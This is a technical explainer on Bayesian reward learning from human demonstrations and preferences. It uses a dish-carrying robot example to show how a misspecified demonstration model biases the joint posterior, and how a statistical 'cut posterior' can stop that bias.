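# Preventing one misspecified feedback channel from corrupting a joint reward posterior

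## Learning one reward function from demonstrations and preferences

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers from human behaviour what a person wants it to achieve. Engineers use it when they cannot write down a good objective by hand. The system learns a *reward function*, a rule that scores whatever it might do, and then plans for a high score. The idea began in control theory. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues recount in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that Kalman studied essentially the same problem in 1964, and that Russell introduced it in 1998 under the name inverse reinforcement learning.

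Much of the evidence about what a person values comes from demonstrations and preferences. A *demonstration* is a record of what a person did, which the system takes as evidence of what that person values. A *preference* is a person's choice of the better of two courses of action. A system can learn from both at once by combining them in a single Bayesian calculation, but then a wrong assumption about how people demonstrate can also distort what the system learns from their preferences. Statisticians have faced the same problem with other kinds of data and have ways to contain it.

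### A reward function with one unknown

Suppose a household robot carries dishes from the kitchen to the dining table. The family wants it to be quick and to keep clear of breakable things. The robot loses one point for every second of a trip and w points for every near miss, so w is the number of seconds the family would gladly wait to avoid one near miss. The robot knows everything about the family's wishes except w.

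At each moment the robot is in some *state* (where it stands, how fast it moves) and takes an *action*. A *trajectory*, written ξ, is a whole sequence of states and actions, here one trip. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it:

R_w(ξ) = −(seconds) − w × (near misses)

Many authors discount later rewards slightly, which matters little on a short trip. Three trips are possible in this house:

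| Trip | Seconds | Near misses | Return | Return if w = 1 | Return if w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the glass shelf at full pace | 10 | 2 | −10 − 2w | −12 | −20 |
| Past the glass shelf, slowing down | 14 | 1 | −14 − w | −15 | −19 |
| Round through the hall | 16 | 0 | −16 | −16 | −16 |

The fast trip past the shelf is best for a family with w = 1, and the hall is best for a family with w = 5. The best route changes at w = 3.

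This reward function is linear in *features*, which are measurable quantities (seconds, near misses). It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With more features, w becomes a list of weights, the *reward parameters*. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, assume a linear reward and take the features as given, so only the weights must be learned. This assumption is less restrictive than it looks because the features can also be learned. For Atari video games, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, first trained a neural network to extract features from the screen and then learned a linear reward from them.

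Bayesian inference about w starts from a *prior*, p(w), which states how plausible each value is before any evidence. A *likelihood*, p(data | w), gives the probability of the observed behaviour if w were the true value. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two into the *posterior*, the plausibility of each value after the evidence:

p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) × p(w)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. We keep the whole distribution, not just the best-fitting value, because different rewards can lead to identical behaviour, a problem that Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the example, flawless drivers with w = 4 and w = 40 both go through the hall every time, so no amount of observation can distinguish them.

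### The likelihood of a preference

The prior and Bayes' theorem involve no psychology. All assumptions about how people behave sit in the likelihood. For preferences the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person picks trajectory ξ₁ over ξ₂ as

p(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂ | w) = exp(β R_w(ξ₁)) / [exp(β R_w(ξ₁)) + exp(β R_w(ξ₂))]

The two returns affect the choice probabilities only through their difference. The *rationality parameter* β determines how reliably the person chooses the trajectory with the higher return. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose either trajectory, and as β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the one with the higher return approaches 1.

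Suppose the robot shows the family the hall trip and the fast shelf trip, and they pick the hall. With β = 0.5, that answer has probability 0.88 if w = 5 and 0.12 if w = 1. If the two values were equally likely beforehand, w = 5 has a posterior probability of 0.88, or odds of about 7 to 1. With β = 2, the same answer would give odds of nearly 3,000 to 1. So β also controls how far each observation moves the posterior.

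Overestimating β therefore does more harm than underestimating it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the family's true w is 5 and someone picks the fast shelf trip by mistake, the likelihood of w = 5 is 12 per cent under β = 0.5 but only 0.03 per cent under β = 2. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward stays among the best-fitting ones for any finite assumed β. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the low side.

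In the formula, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so the data alone cannot distinguish the two, and the reward scale has to be fixed another way. Here the penalty of one point per second fixes it, while Bıyık and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector instead.

### The likelihood of a demonstration

Now a family member steers the robot by remote control. At the kitchen door there are two actions, towards the shelf or towards the hall. A single action has no return of its own, since its worth depends on what comes after. The standard model uses the *optimal action value* Q_w(s, a): the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The probability of each action is then

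p(a | s, w) = exp(β Q_w(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_w(s, b))

where the sum runs over every action b available in that state. A *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and researchers call this one Boltzmann-rational. The likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product of these probabilities over its steps. Ramachandran and Amir brought the model into Bayesian reward learning in 2007, and it is still standard; Bajgar and colleagues use it unchanged. Here β = 0 describes a driver who steers at random, and a very large β one who never takes a worse action than necessary.

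At the kitchen door, turning towards the hall has a value of −16 for any w. Turning towards the shelf has the value of the better of the two shelf trips, which is −12 at full pace if w = 1 and −19 at the slower pace if w = 5. With β = 0.5, the driver turns towards the hall with probability 0.12 if w = 1 and 0.82 if w = 5.

The calculation included the slow shelf trip even though nobody drove it. To score a demonstration, the system must know the best continuation of every action the driver passed up, and that continuation changes with w. To score a preference, it needs only the returns of two trajectories it already has. The difference in computation is trivial in a house with three trips, but in a realistic task the system must solve a new planning problem for each candidate reward. Sampling methods explore the posterior by scoring candidates one after another, so they repeat this planning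 many times. Brown and colleagues identify it as the main bottleneck, since learning the optimal action values for a single reward can take hours or days in complex visual tasks. With a preference likelihood alone, they drew 100,000 samples from a reward posterior in five minutes on a laptop.

Some methods avoid this planning. Bajgar and colleagues learn a distribution over optimal action values and compute the rewards from it in one step, whereas computing action values from rewards takes a full round of planning. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) treats each demonstration as a preference for the demonstrated trajectory over random behaviour. The first method saves computation but keeps the Boltzmann model's assumption that the driver at the kitchen door has already worked out how best to pass the shelf and weighs the two turns accordingly.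 This requires much more reasoning than comparing two finished trips.

### Why combine them

A demonstration carries a lot of information, because each step is evidence against all the actions the person did not take. But it covers few situations. If a person always drives the robot through the hall, the demonstrations don't show how it should behave next to the shelf. Bıyık and colleagues add that demonstrations are often noisy. With preferences, the system can choose which situations to ask about and can isolate one fine distinction at a time. However, the answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information, enough at best to halve the range of possibilities.

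Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, made this trade-off precise for teachers who never err. In a small grid world with a budget of five queries, demonstrations left the smallest region of weights compatible with the feedback. With unlimited queries the order reversed, and they prove that complete comparisons always leave a strictly smaller region than complete demonstrations. The robot example illustrates why comparisons can narrow the region further. If w = 5, flawless driving from the kitchen door shows only that w is at least 3. When asked to compare the two shelf trips, the same person picks the slower one, which shows that w is at least 4.

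A common approach is therefore to start with demonstrations and refine the reward estimate with preferences, as Bıyık and colleagues do in the DemPref algorithm. But Ghosal and colleagues found that when people act very suboptimally, the system learns more from comparisons than from demonstrations, even if both have the same β. The two β values may also differ, because steering a robot is usually harder than saying which of two trips looked better.

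### One formula for every kind of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how to model such different evidence in the same way. They treat every piece of feedback as a person's approximately rational choice from a set of options. A *grounding function* ψ maps each option to a trajectory, which gives the option a return. The probability of choosing option c is then proportional to exp(β R_w(ψ(c))).

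For a preference, the options are the two trajectories shown, and the grounding function maps each one to itself. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have produced, though nobody lists them. The scheme also covers behaviour that does not look like an answer. If someone hits the robot's off switch as it speeds towards the shelf, the options were to press the switch or not. Pressing it corresponds to the trajectory so far followed by standing still, and the robot can conclude that this was better than what it was about to do.

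Jeon and colleagues also describe a variant in which the options are single actions and Q replaces the return, which gives the demonstration likelihood above. Ghosal and colleagues prefer this version when chance affects outcomes, because a person cannot choose a whole trajectory in advance if, for example, the floor might be slippery. Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from a simple model of a person who settles for "good enough". Among all patterns of choice whose average return falls short of the best by a given margin, the Boltzmann pattern has the greatest entropy, which means it adds the fewest assumptions beyond that margin. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

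A *feedback channel* is one kind of human feedback together with the likelihood that interprets it. Write P for the set of preferences and D for the set of demonstrations, and let each channel have its own rationality parameter, β_P and β_D. Bayes' theorem gives

p(w | P, D) ∝ p(w) × p(P, D | w)

If the two channels are independent once w is known, the last factor splits in two:

p(w | P, D) ∝ p(w) × p(P | w, β_P) × p(D | w, β_D)

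Each of these factors is a product over individual answers or driving steps, and the full expression is the joint posterior. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) adds a factor for physical corrections. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks to approximate the joint posterior for four channels.

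In the example, the family's preference for the hall multiplied the odds in favour of w = 5 by 7.4. One demonstration through the hall multiplies them by another 6.9. Together, the preference and the demonstration raise the probability of w = 5 from 50 to 98 per cent. The likelihoods, with their β values and the amount of data, determine how much each channel counts, so nobody has to choose the weights separately.

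### Two assumptions behind the product

The formula holds only if the channels are independent given w. They are not independent if, for example, a person drives through the hall out of habit and then prefers the hall trip on screen because it looks familiar. One habit then enters the product twice, as if it were two separate facts about the family's wishes. The formula also assumes independence within each channel, where violating the assumption can do more damage. Ten demonstrations through the hall multiply the odds by more than 200 million, even if all ten come from a single habit.

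Every likelihood must also be right. A likelihood is *misspecified* when no value of its parameters makes it match the real source of the data. A badly chosen β is a milder fault. If the driver is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.5 and the system assumes 2, a better value exists and data can reveal it. Ghosal and colleagues, for instance, estimate β by asking people for feedback about a reward that the system already knows.

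Demonstration models are normally misspecified. Skalse and Abate think it unrealistic to expect otherwise, because the link between what people want and what they do is too complicated. Most models assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, and experiments on human choice contradict both assumptions. A model can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) imagine a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she notices only their flashy packet. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper packet concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

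Adjusting β cannot account for errors that have a consistent direction. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Suppose the same is true of the robot, so that the family's true w is 5 but the impatient person at the controls turns towards the shelf seven times out of ten. At w = 5, the Boltzmann model predicts the hall at least half the time, whatever the value of β_D. Nor should w be adjusted to fit the driver's choices, since it stands for what the family wants and the preferences depend on it as well. If the calculation adjusts it anyway, w = 1 with β_D at about 0.2 reproduces the driver's choices at the door exactly, but is wrong about what the family wants.

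## How a wrong demonstration model distorts the joint posterior

The impatient driver's choices at the kitchen door can outweigh the family's feedback in the joint posterior. The family's true w is 5, but the driver turns towards the shelf seven times out of ten. Suppose the system considers only w = 1 and w = 5, and assumes β = 0.5 for both channels. Each turn towards the shelf multiplies the odds for w = 1 by 4.8, and each turn towards the hall divides them by 6.9. Because shelf turns are more frequent, the odds for the wrong value grow by a factor of about 1.7 per decision on average.

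By contrast, if the family compares the hall trip with the fast shelf trip, and makes mistakes as often as the model assumes, each answer multiplies the odds in favour of w = 5 by about 4.6 on average. One answer therefore offsets about three driving decisions. With 10 answers and 40 decisions in their expected proportions, the joint posterior favours the wrong value by about 300 to 1. With 100 answers and 400 decisions in the same proportions, the odds are about 10²⁵ to 1.

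Estimating β_D from the data only partly helps. At w = 5, the system can then model the driver as steering at random, so the demonstrations count for less. They still outweigh the answers if there are more than about 18 decisions for every answer.

### The running example

A version with bell-shaped likelihoods makes the arithmetic easier. The family's true w is now 1.0, and w can take any value. The person at the controls is nervous with the remote control and keeps further from the shelf than the family wants. The preferences give a normal likelihood centred on 1.0 with a precision of 25. *Precision* is one divided by the variance, so the standard deviation is 0.2. The demonstrations give a normal likelihood centred on 1.5 with a precision of 100, so they have a bias of 0.5. The prior is flat. The joint posterior, which statisticians call the *full posterior*, is then

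p(w | P, D) ∝ exp(−½ × 25 (w − 1.0)²) × exp(−½ × 100 (w − 1.5)²)

The product of two normal curves is another normal curve. Its precision is the sum of the two precisions, and its mean is their precision-weighted average:

precision = 25 + 100 = 125

mean = (25 × 1.0 + 100 × 1.5) / 125 = 1.4

| Evidence used | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences alone | 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.61 to 1.39 |
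| Demonstrations alone | 1.5 | 0.100 | 1.30 to 1.70 |
| Both (full posterior) | 1.4 | 0.089 | 1.22 to 1.58 |

The true value is about 4.5 standard deviations below the mean of the full posterior. Adding the demonstrations narrowed the posterior and moved it away from a correct answer.

The demonstrations supply 80 per cent of the precision, so they receive 80 per cent of the weight, and 80 per cent of their bias reaches the posterior. But the system calculates their precision assuming that the demonstration model is right. This precision depends on the number of driving steps and the assumed β_D, and overestimating β_D inflates it. If the demonstrations' precision had been 25, the same bias would have given a posterior mean of 1.25 and an interval from 0.97 to 1.53, which includes the true value.

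Disagreement between the channels does not widen the posterior. Its standard deviation would be 0.089 even if the demonstrations were centred on 15. A larger gap between the centres lowers the unnormalised posterior by a constant factor, but normalisation removes that factor, and with it the sign of the conflict.

### Why more data does not help

A *module* is a part of a joint model with its own data and likelihood. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (Frazier and Nott, 2023) analyses two modules that share a parameter. In reward learning, the shared parameter is w. The preferences form a trusted module, and the demonstrations form a suspect one with its own extra parameters φ, such as β_D.

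Frazier and Nott assume that the trusted model is right and that, at the true w, no value of φ makes the suspect likelihood match the process that generated the data. They call this mismatch gross misspecification. The impatient driver is an example, since no β_D fits his choices at w = 5.

What happens next depends on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly a model f describes data from a true source h:

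KL(h ‖ f) = average over data from h of log [h(data) / f(data)]

On average, each new observation changes the log odds between two parameter values by the difference between their divergences. These changes add up, so the posterior concentrates on the value with the smallest divergence. Frazier and Nott prove that if this value has a different w from the true one, the probability that the full posterior assigns to values near the true w falls to zero as data accumulate. A posterior for w based only on the trusted module concentrates on the true w.

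In the running example, the closest value is 1.4, which minimises 25(w − 1.0)² + 100(w − 1.5)². The 95 per cent interval shrinks to between 1.31 and 1.49 with four times as much data from both channels, and to between 1.38 and 1.42 with a hundred times as much. Collecting more preferences alone eventually works, but the family would have to answer about 22 times as many questions before the interval included 1.0.

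A stable estimate is therefore not evidence that the demonstration model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes this fault, behavioural misspecification, from statistical misspecification, in which the learner's functions are too simple to fit the data. Under behavioural misspecification, the model still implies a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's actual reward.

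### A wrong β

When a system learns from demonstrations alone, a wrong β_D can be harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the learned reward still ranks all policies correctly. The ranking does not change because the wrong β_D only rescales the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes.

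This works only if the whole reward can scale up or down. The robot's fixed penalty per second prevents that, and in any joint posterior w must also fit the preferences. An error in β can therefore distort the estimate of w. For example, a driver with β = 0.5 and w = 5 turns towards the hall 82 per cent of the time. A system that assumes β = 2 can reproduce that figure exactly only if it sets w to about 3.4.

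### Wrong options

Nobody lists the options behind a demonstration, so the system has to guess them, which it usually doesn't have to do for preferences. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the demonstration model's assumption of complete information about the available choices as a limitation.

Freedman and colleagues simulated wrong guesses in four grids of 20 by 20 squares with lava and a goal worth 2 points. The robot had to learn how much the person minded lava and extra steps. A simulated person chose the best demonstration from one set of routes, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from another set. *Regret* was the true return that the robot lost by planning with the resulting reward estimate instead of the one it would have learned from the correct set. There were 24 trials for each kind of error:

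| Options the robot assumes | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a typical error did not make the robot's plan worse. The mean in the last row is high because of rare cases with regret as high as 24.7. In these cases, the person had only bad routes to choose from and took the least bad one. The robot assumed that shorter routes with less lava were available, so it concluded that the person liked long routes through lava.

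The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two sets turns one error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the person would pick the same demonstration from either set and the sets are as likely to be swapped as not. However, assuming too few options made the robot overconfident, while assuming too many made it underconfident. Overconfidence does extra damage in a joint posterior because it reduces the influence of the preferences. This supports their advice to err towards assuming too many options.

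Most of these sets were drawn at random, but people don't overlook options at random. In a more realistic test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, perhaps because the word "goal" suggests an endpoint. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. This small mistake produced a regret of 0.67.

### Wrong plans, discount rates and dynamics

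People also plan badly in consistent ways. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites research showing that people underestimate inertia, overestimate their control over chance events and give too much weight to immediate rewards. If a driver doesn't realise that the robot slides on a polished floor, he may drive it past the shelf at full speed, expecting no near misses. A system that assumes he understands the floor perfectly will conclude that he hardly minds near misses.

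Demonstrators may also improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses this case and points out that earlier work on uncertain or suboptimal people assumed their policy stayed fixed.

The discount rate is a subtler problem. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give an example in which a person can go from A to C directly or through B. Any reward function can be changed by adding 90 points to the step from A to B and subtracting 100 from the step from B to C. If the person discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, these changes cancel, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. The person's behavior stays the same, so no demonstration can distinguish the new reward from the old one.

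But with a discount factor of 0.89, the detour is worth one point more than before. If the changes were a thousand times larger, it would be worth a thousand points more, enough to reverse almost any choice between the routes. Because both people behave the same way, a system that wrongly assumes 0.89 gives the same answer for both, so it must be badly wrong about at least one. The argument still works if the two discount factors are much closer together, since larger changes to the reward make up for the smaller gap.

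Wrong beliefs about the *dynamics* (what each action leads to) cause the same trouble. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where moving right leads straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 point for each outcome, and another could give −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give 1 point on average, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the grid weren't slippery, moving right would earn 1 point under the first function and −1 under the second.

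### How much error a demonstration model tolerates

In 2023, Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors the standard models are robust to. They assume unlimited demonstrations and a system that chooses a reward whose predicted behaviour matches the behaviour it observes. They ask whether this reward ranks every policy correctly or, less strictly, has the right optimal policies.

If the system assumes that people always act optimally, neither guarantee holds when that assumption is even slightly wrong. The Boltzmann model still ranks all policies correctly if the real demonstrator differs from it only in β, but not under any other error. It identifies the optimal policies correctly for a much wider group of demonstrators, those who take every action sometimes and the best action most often. The impatient driver is outside even this group, because he usually turns towards the shelf although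 the hall is the best choice.

No standard model guarantees the right optimal policies if the system has the wrong discount rate or dynamics. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper shows that even a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee nearly correct optimal policies, although they had earlier presumed that it would.

The distance between two reward functions in that paper is 0 when they rank all policies in the same order, 1 when the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 when the rewards are roughly unrelated. A small distance guarantees that planning with one reward instead of the other can reduce performance only slightly. If the discount rate or the dynamics are even slightly wrong, the standard demonstration models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

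Skalse and Abate also consider demonstrators whose behaviour is always close to the model's prediction. A model is robust to these small deviations only if it always predicts clearly different behaviour for very different rewards. The Boltzmann model fails this test, as does every other model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward. The Boltzmann model predicts almost random behaviour for a person who cares very little about the outcome, and nearly the same behaviour for someone who cares equally little but wants the opposite, so a tiny deviation is enough to confuse the two. Requiring all reward functions to have the same overall size does not help, because most of that size can come from terms that have no effect on behaviour.

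These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of reward functions rules out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a model could fail their test and still work for most rewards.

### When small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues start with a similar warning. If actions vary continuously, then for any set of demonstrations they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the system gets badly wrong. They change the person's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the actions in the data, and they think such a person is unlikely to exist.

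Their main result is more hopeful. Write θ* for the true reward parameters and θ̂ for the best-fitting ones under the assumed model. Then, on average over data sets,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL(real behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)

The divergence is an average over the states the person visits, calculated at the true reward. A more accurate model of the person therefore gives a tighter bound on the error. The constant c comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which means that the log-likelihood of every action curves downwards by at least a fixed amount as the reward parameters vary.

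Hong and colleagues show that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error when the discount rate or dynamics are wrong. This bound is loose when people plan far ahead. For wrong dynamics, it contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This factor is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99.

They tested the prediction in three small grids, where a simulated demonstrator could walk past lava to a distant goal or stop at a nearer place with a smaller reward. The system had to infer the value of the goal. Some demonstrators underestimated the risk of slipping and others were short-sighted. As their behaviour moved further from the assumed model, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The system had to infer the pad's location from simulated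 players who misjudged their engines or had not finished learning the game.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players, then moved the system's model of human behaviour step by step from near-optimal play towards this policy. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved. But each step mixed in more of the correct model, which a researcher trying to improve a model of human behaviour does not have.

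### How both can be true

Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including one that gives 90 points for one step and subtracts 100 on the next. Hong and colleagues inferred a single number in each experiment, and the robot's reward depends only on seconds and near misses, so neither setup allows a reward like that. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of rewards can remove their counterexamples, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

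Skalse and Abate also measure error differently, objecting that two rewards can have nearly equal parameters and still rank all policies in opposite orders. This can happen when all the weights are close to zero, but fixing the time penalty at one point per second prevents it in the robot example.

Strong log-concavity is harder to defend. Skalse and Abate call it opaque, and Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple grid in which a natural policy violates it. They warn that someone who relies on the limit when the assumption fails could get catastrophically bad results without noticing.

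The kitchen door example also violates log-concavity. At w = 4, the best way past the shelf changes from full pace to slow. Beyond that point, the value of turning towards the shelf falls half as fast with w as it did before, so the log-likelihood of a shelf turn bends upward. Such bends can appear wherever the best plan changes with the reward. A Bradley–Terry preference likelihood with a linear reward has none, because it compares two fixed trajectories whose returns are linear in w.

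Even when every assumption holds, the encouraging results guarantee less than a joint posterior needs. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers demonstrators who follow a slightly wrong reward in every environment. The learned reward then works in new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour does. In the nervous driver's case, the method would accurately learn w = 1.5.

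The error bound found by Hong and colleagues allows the same error. Suppose each demonstration is a reading of w with normally distributed noise and a bias of 0.5. The likelihood is strongly log-concave, and with unlimited demonstrations the bound on the squared error is exactly 0.25, which allows an error of 0.5. The demonstrations alone produce that error, and each new one narrows their posterior around 1.5. Skalse and Abate suggest combining demonstrations with other sources of data. In the running example, adding the preferences through Bayes' theorem reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.4.

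## The cut posterior: stopping demonstrations from informing the reward

In the running example, the preferences alone lead to the right answer, and including the demonstrations causes the error. A system can avoid this error by learning w from the preferences and using the demonstrations only to learn about the demonstrator. Statisticians call this *cutting feedback*, where "feedback" means influence that flows back from one part of a model to another, not the answers and demonstrations that people give. The result is the *cut posterior*, a distribution over w and the demonstrator parameters φ.

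### Origins in pharmacology and epidemiology

Drug researchers often link a pharmacokinetic model, which describes a drug's concentration in the body over time, to a pharmacodynamic model, which describes the drug's effects. They generally trust the pharmacokinetic model more, as Jacob, Murray and colleagues explain in *Better together* (2017). In a joint Bayesian analysis, however, a poor model of the drug's effects can change the estimates of its concentration in the blood. Some researchers therefore fitted the pharmacokinetic model first and then treated its estimates as known, which protected the estimates but ignored their uncertainty.

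The cut function in the statistics program WinBUGS offered a way to keep that uncertainty by letting information pass between two parts of a model in one direction only. The function was only an instruction to leave out certain terms during sampling. Bayarri, Berger and Liu (2009), in *Modularization in Bayesian analysis, with emphasis on analysis of computer models*, treated the problem of suspect information more generally. Plummer (2015), in *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models*, wrote down the distribution the cut function was meant to produce and showed that WinBUGS did not reliably produce it.

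Plummer's example concerns cervical cancer and the roughly 20 "high-risk" types of human papillomavirus (HPV) that cause it. Surveys in 13 countries measured how many women aged 55 to 64 carried these viruses, and cancer registries counted cases in the same populations. The survey module estimates the share of infected women in each country. The cancer module assumes that the logarithm of the cancer rate increases linearly with this share, and that the number of cases differs from the prediction only by chance.

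The straight line is speculative, and cancer rates also depend on factors such as screening. If a country has fewer cases than the line predicts, the joint model can improve its fit by lowering the estimated share of infected women, even though the survey measured that share directly. Frazier and Nott use the same example and explain that the slope then loses its meaning too, because its inputs are wrong. Plummer found that the slope's distributions under the full and cut posteriors hardly overlapped. Under the cut, nearly all the uncertainty about the slope came from uncertainty about the infected shares.

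Nobody knows the true slope, so the example cannot show which answer is more accurate. Nott, Drovandi and Frazier (2023), in *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models*, ran a simulation with a known answer, using 100 groups of 10 observations each. The trusted module estimated how widely the observations scatter within each group, and the suspect module assumed that the group means follow a normal distribution centered at zero. One group had a mean of 10, about seven standard deviations from zero. Over 100 repetitions, the cut posterior estimated the scatter within that group more accurately than the full posterior.

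Reward learning from preferences and demonstrations has the same structure as the HPV study:

| | HPV study | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| Shared unknowns | Share of infected women in each country | Reward parameters w |
| Trusted data | Surveys | Preferences |
| Suspect data | Cancer registries | Demonstrations |
| Unknowns of the suspect model only | Height and slope of the line | Demonstrator parameters φ |

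Searches up to December 2026 found no published study that applies a cut posterior to reward learning. *Optimization-centric Cutting Feedback for Semiparametric Models* (Tan, Nott and Frazier, 2026) lists drug modelling, air pollution, causal inference and archaeology among the fields that use cuts. Cutting a demonstration model therefore borrows a method from statistics. The formulas carry over because the structure is the same, but nobody appears to have tested them on human feedback.

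### Removing the feedback term

Suppose β_P is known, so that the preference likelihood depends only on w. The full posterior for w and φ has two factors:

p(w, φ | P, D) = p(w | P, D) × p(φ | w, D)

The second factor does not contain P because, for a given w, the preferences carry no further information about the demonstrator. The first factor is the full posterior for w. By Bayes' theorem,

p(w | P, D) ∝ p(w) × p(P | w) × p(D | w)

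The product p(w) × p(P | w) is proportional to p(w | P), the posterior from the preferences alone. Therefore

p(w | P, D) ∝ p(w | P) × p(D | w)

Jacob and colleagues call p(D | w) the *feedback* term. It is the probability of the demonstrations for a given w, averaged over everything the system considers possible about the demonstrator:

p(D | w) = ∫ p(D | w, φ) p(φ | w) dφ

The demonstrations affect w only through this term. The cut deletes it and rescales what remains so that the probabilities add up to one, which leaves p(w | P). The factor for φ stays as it was:

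p_cut(w, φ | P, D) = p(w | P) × p(φ | w, D)

Information now flows only from w to φ. In principle, the system can draw a value of w from the preference posterior, learn φ from the demonstrations as if that value were true, and repeat many times. Plummer points out that statisticians handle missing data in the same way, by filling in each gap with many plausible values and analysing the data once for each. Computing the cut posterior is harder than this suggests, because the denominator of p(φ | w, D) is the feedback term.

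In a small version of the kitchen door example, suppose the system considers only w = 1 and w = 5, with equal prior probability, and gives β_D an equal prior probability of being 0.2 or 0.5. The family answers one question, saying they prefer the hall trip to the fast shelf trip. The impatient driver then makes ten turns, seven towards the shelf and three towards the hall.

| | w = 1 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|
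| Posterior from the preference alone | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the ten turns if β_D = 0.2 (millionths) | 2,218 | 189 |
| Probability of the ten turns if β_D = 0.5 (millionths) | 697 | 4 |
| Feedback term: average of the two (millionths) | 1,457 | 96 |
| Full posterior | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Cut posterior | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The feedback term is about 15 times as large for w = 1 as for w = 5. The family's answer gave odds of 7.4 to 1 in favour of w = 5, so the full posterior favours w = 1, the wrong value, by 2 to 1. The cut posterior leaves out the feedback term and keeps the family's answer.

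### What happens to the reward

Under the cut, the distribution of w is exactly the posterior from the preferences. In the running example, it has a mean of 1.0, which is the true value, and a standard deviation of 0.2. A thousand more demonstrations would not change it, because the system doesn't use them to estimate the reward. It therefore also loses any precision they could have added.

A robot that plans with the cut posterior therefore chooses the same routes as a robot that never saw a demonstration, as long as its plans depend only on w. A developer who wants only the reward can run the preference model without calculating a cut posterior. Reward learning differs in this way from many uses of the cut, because its main quantity of interest, w, belongs to the trusted module. In the HPV study, the researchers mainly wanted the slope, which belongs to the suspect module, and needed the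 infected shares only as inputs.

The cut protects w from errors in the demonstration model, but not from errors in the preference model or the prior for w, which the demonstrations can no longer help correct. Suppose the developer gives the robot a prior for w centred on 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The full posterior then has a mean of 1.67 and the cut posterior a mean of 2.0, which is further from the true value of 1.0. Tan and colleagues simulated a similar case with a small reliable sample, a large biased one and a poor prior for the shared parameter. Both the full posterior and the ordinary cut posterior were misleading. Their version of the cut, which limits the influence of the prior, did better.

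### What the system learns about the demonstrator

What the cut adds to the preference posterior is p(φ | w, D), an estimate of the demonstrator. Suppose the system allows for a bias b in the running example. It expects the nervous driver's demonstrations to centre on w + b and starts with no opinion about b. Since the demonstrations centre on 1.5, b must be close to 1.5 − w for any given w, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging over the cut posterior for w gives

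mean of b = 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5

standard deviation of b = √(0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.22

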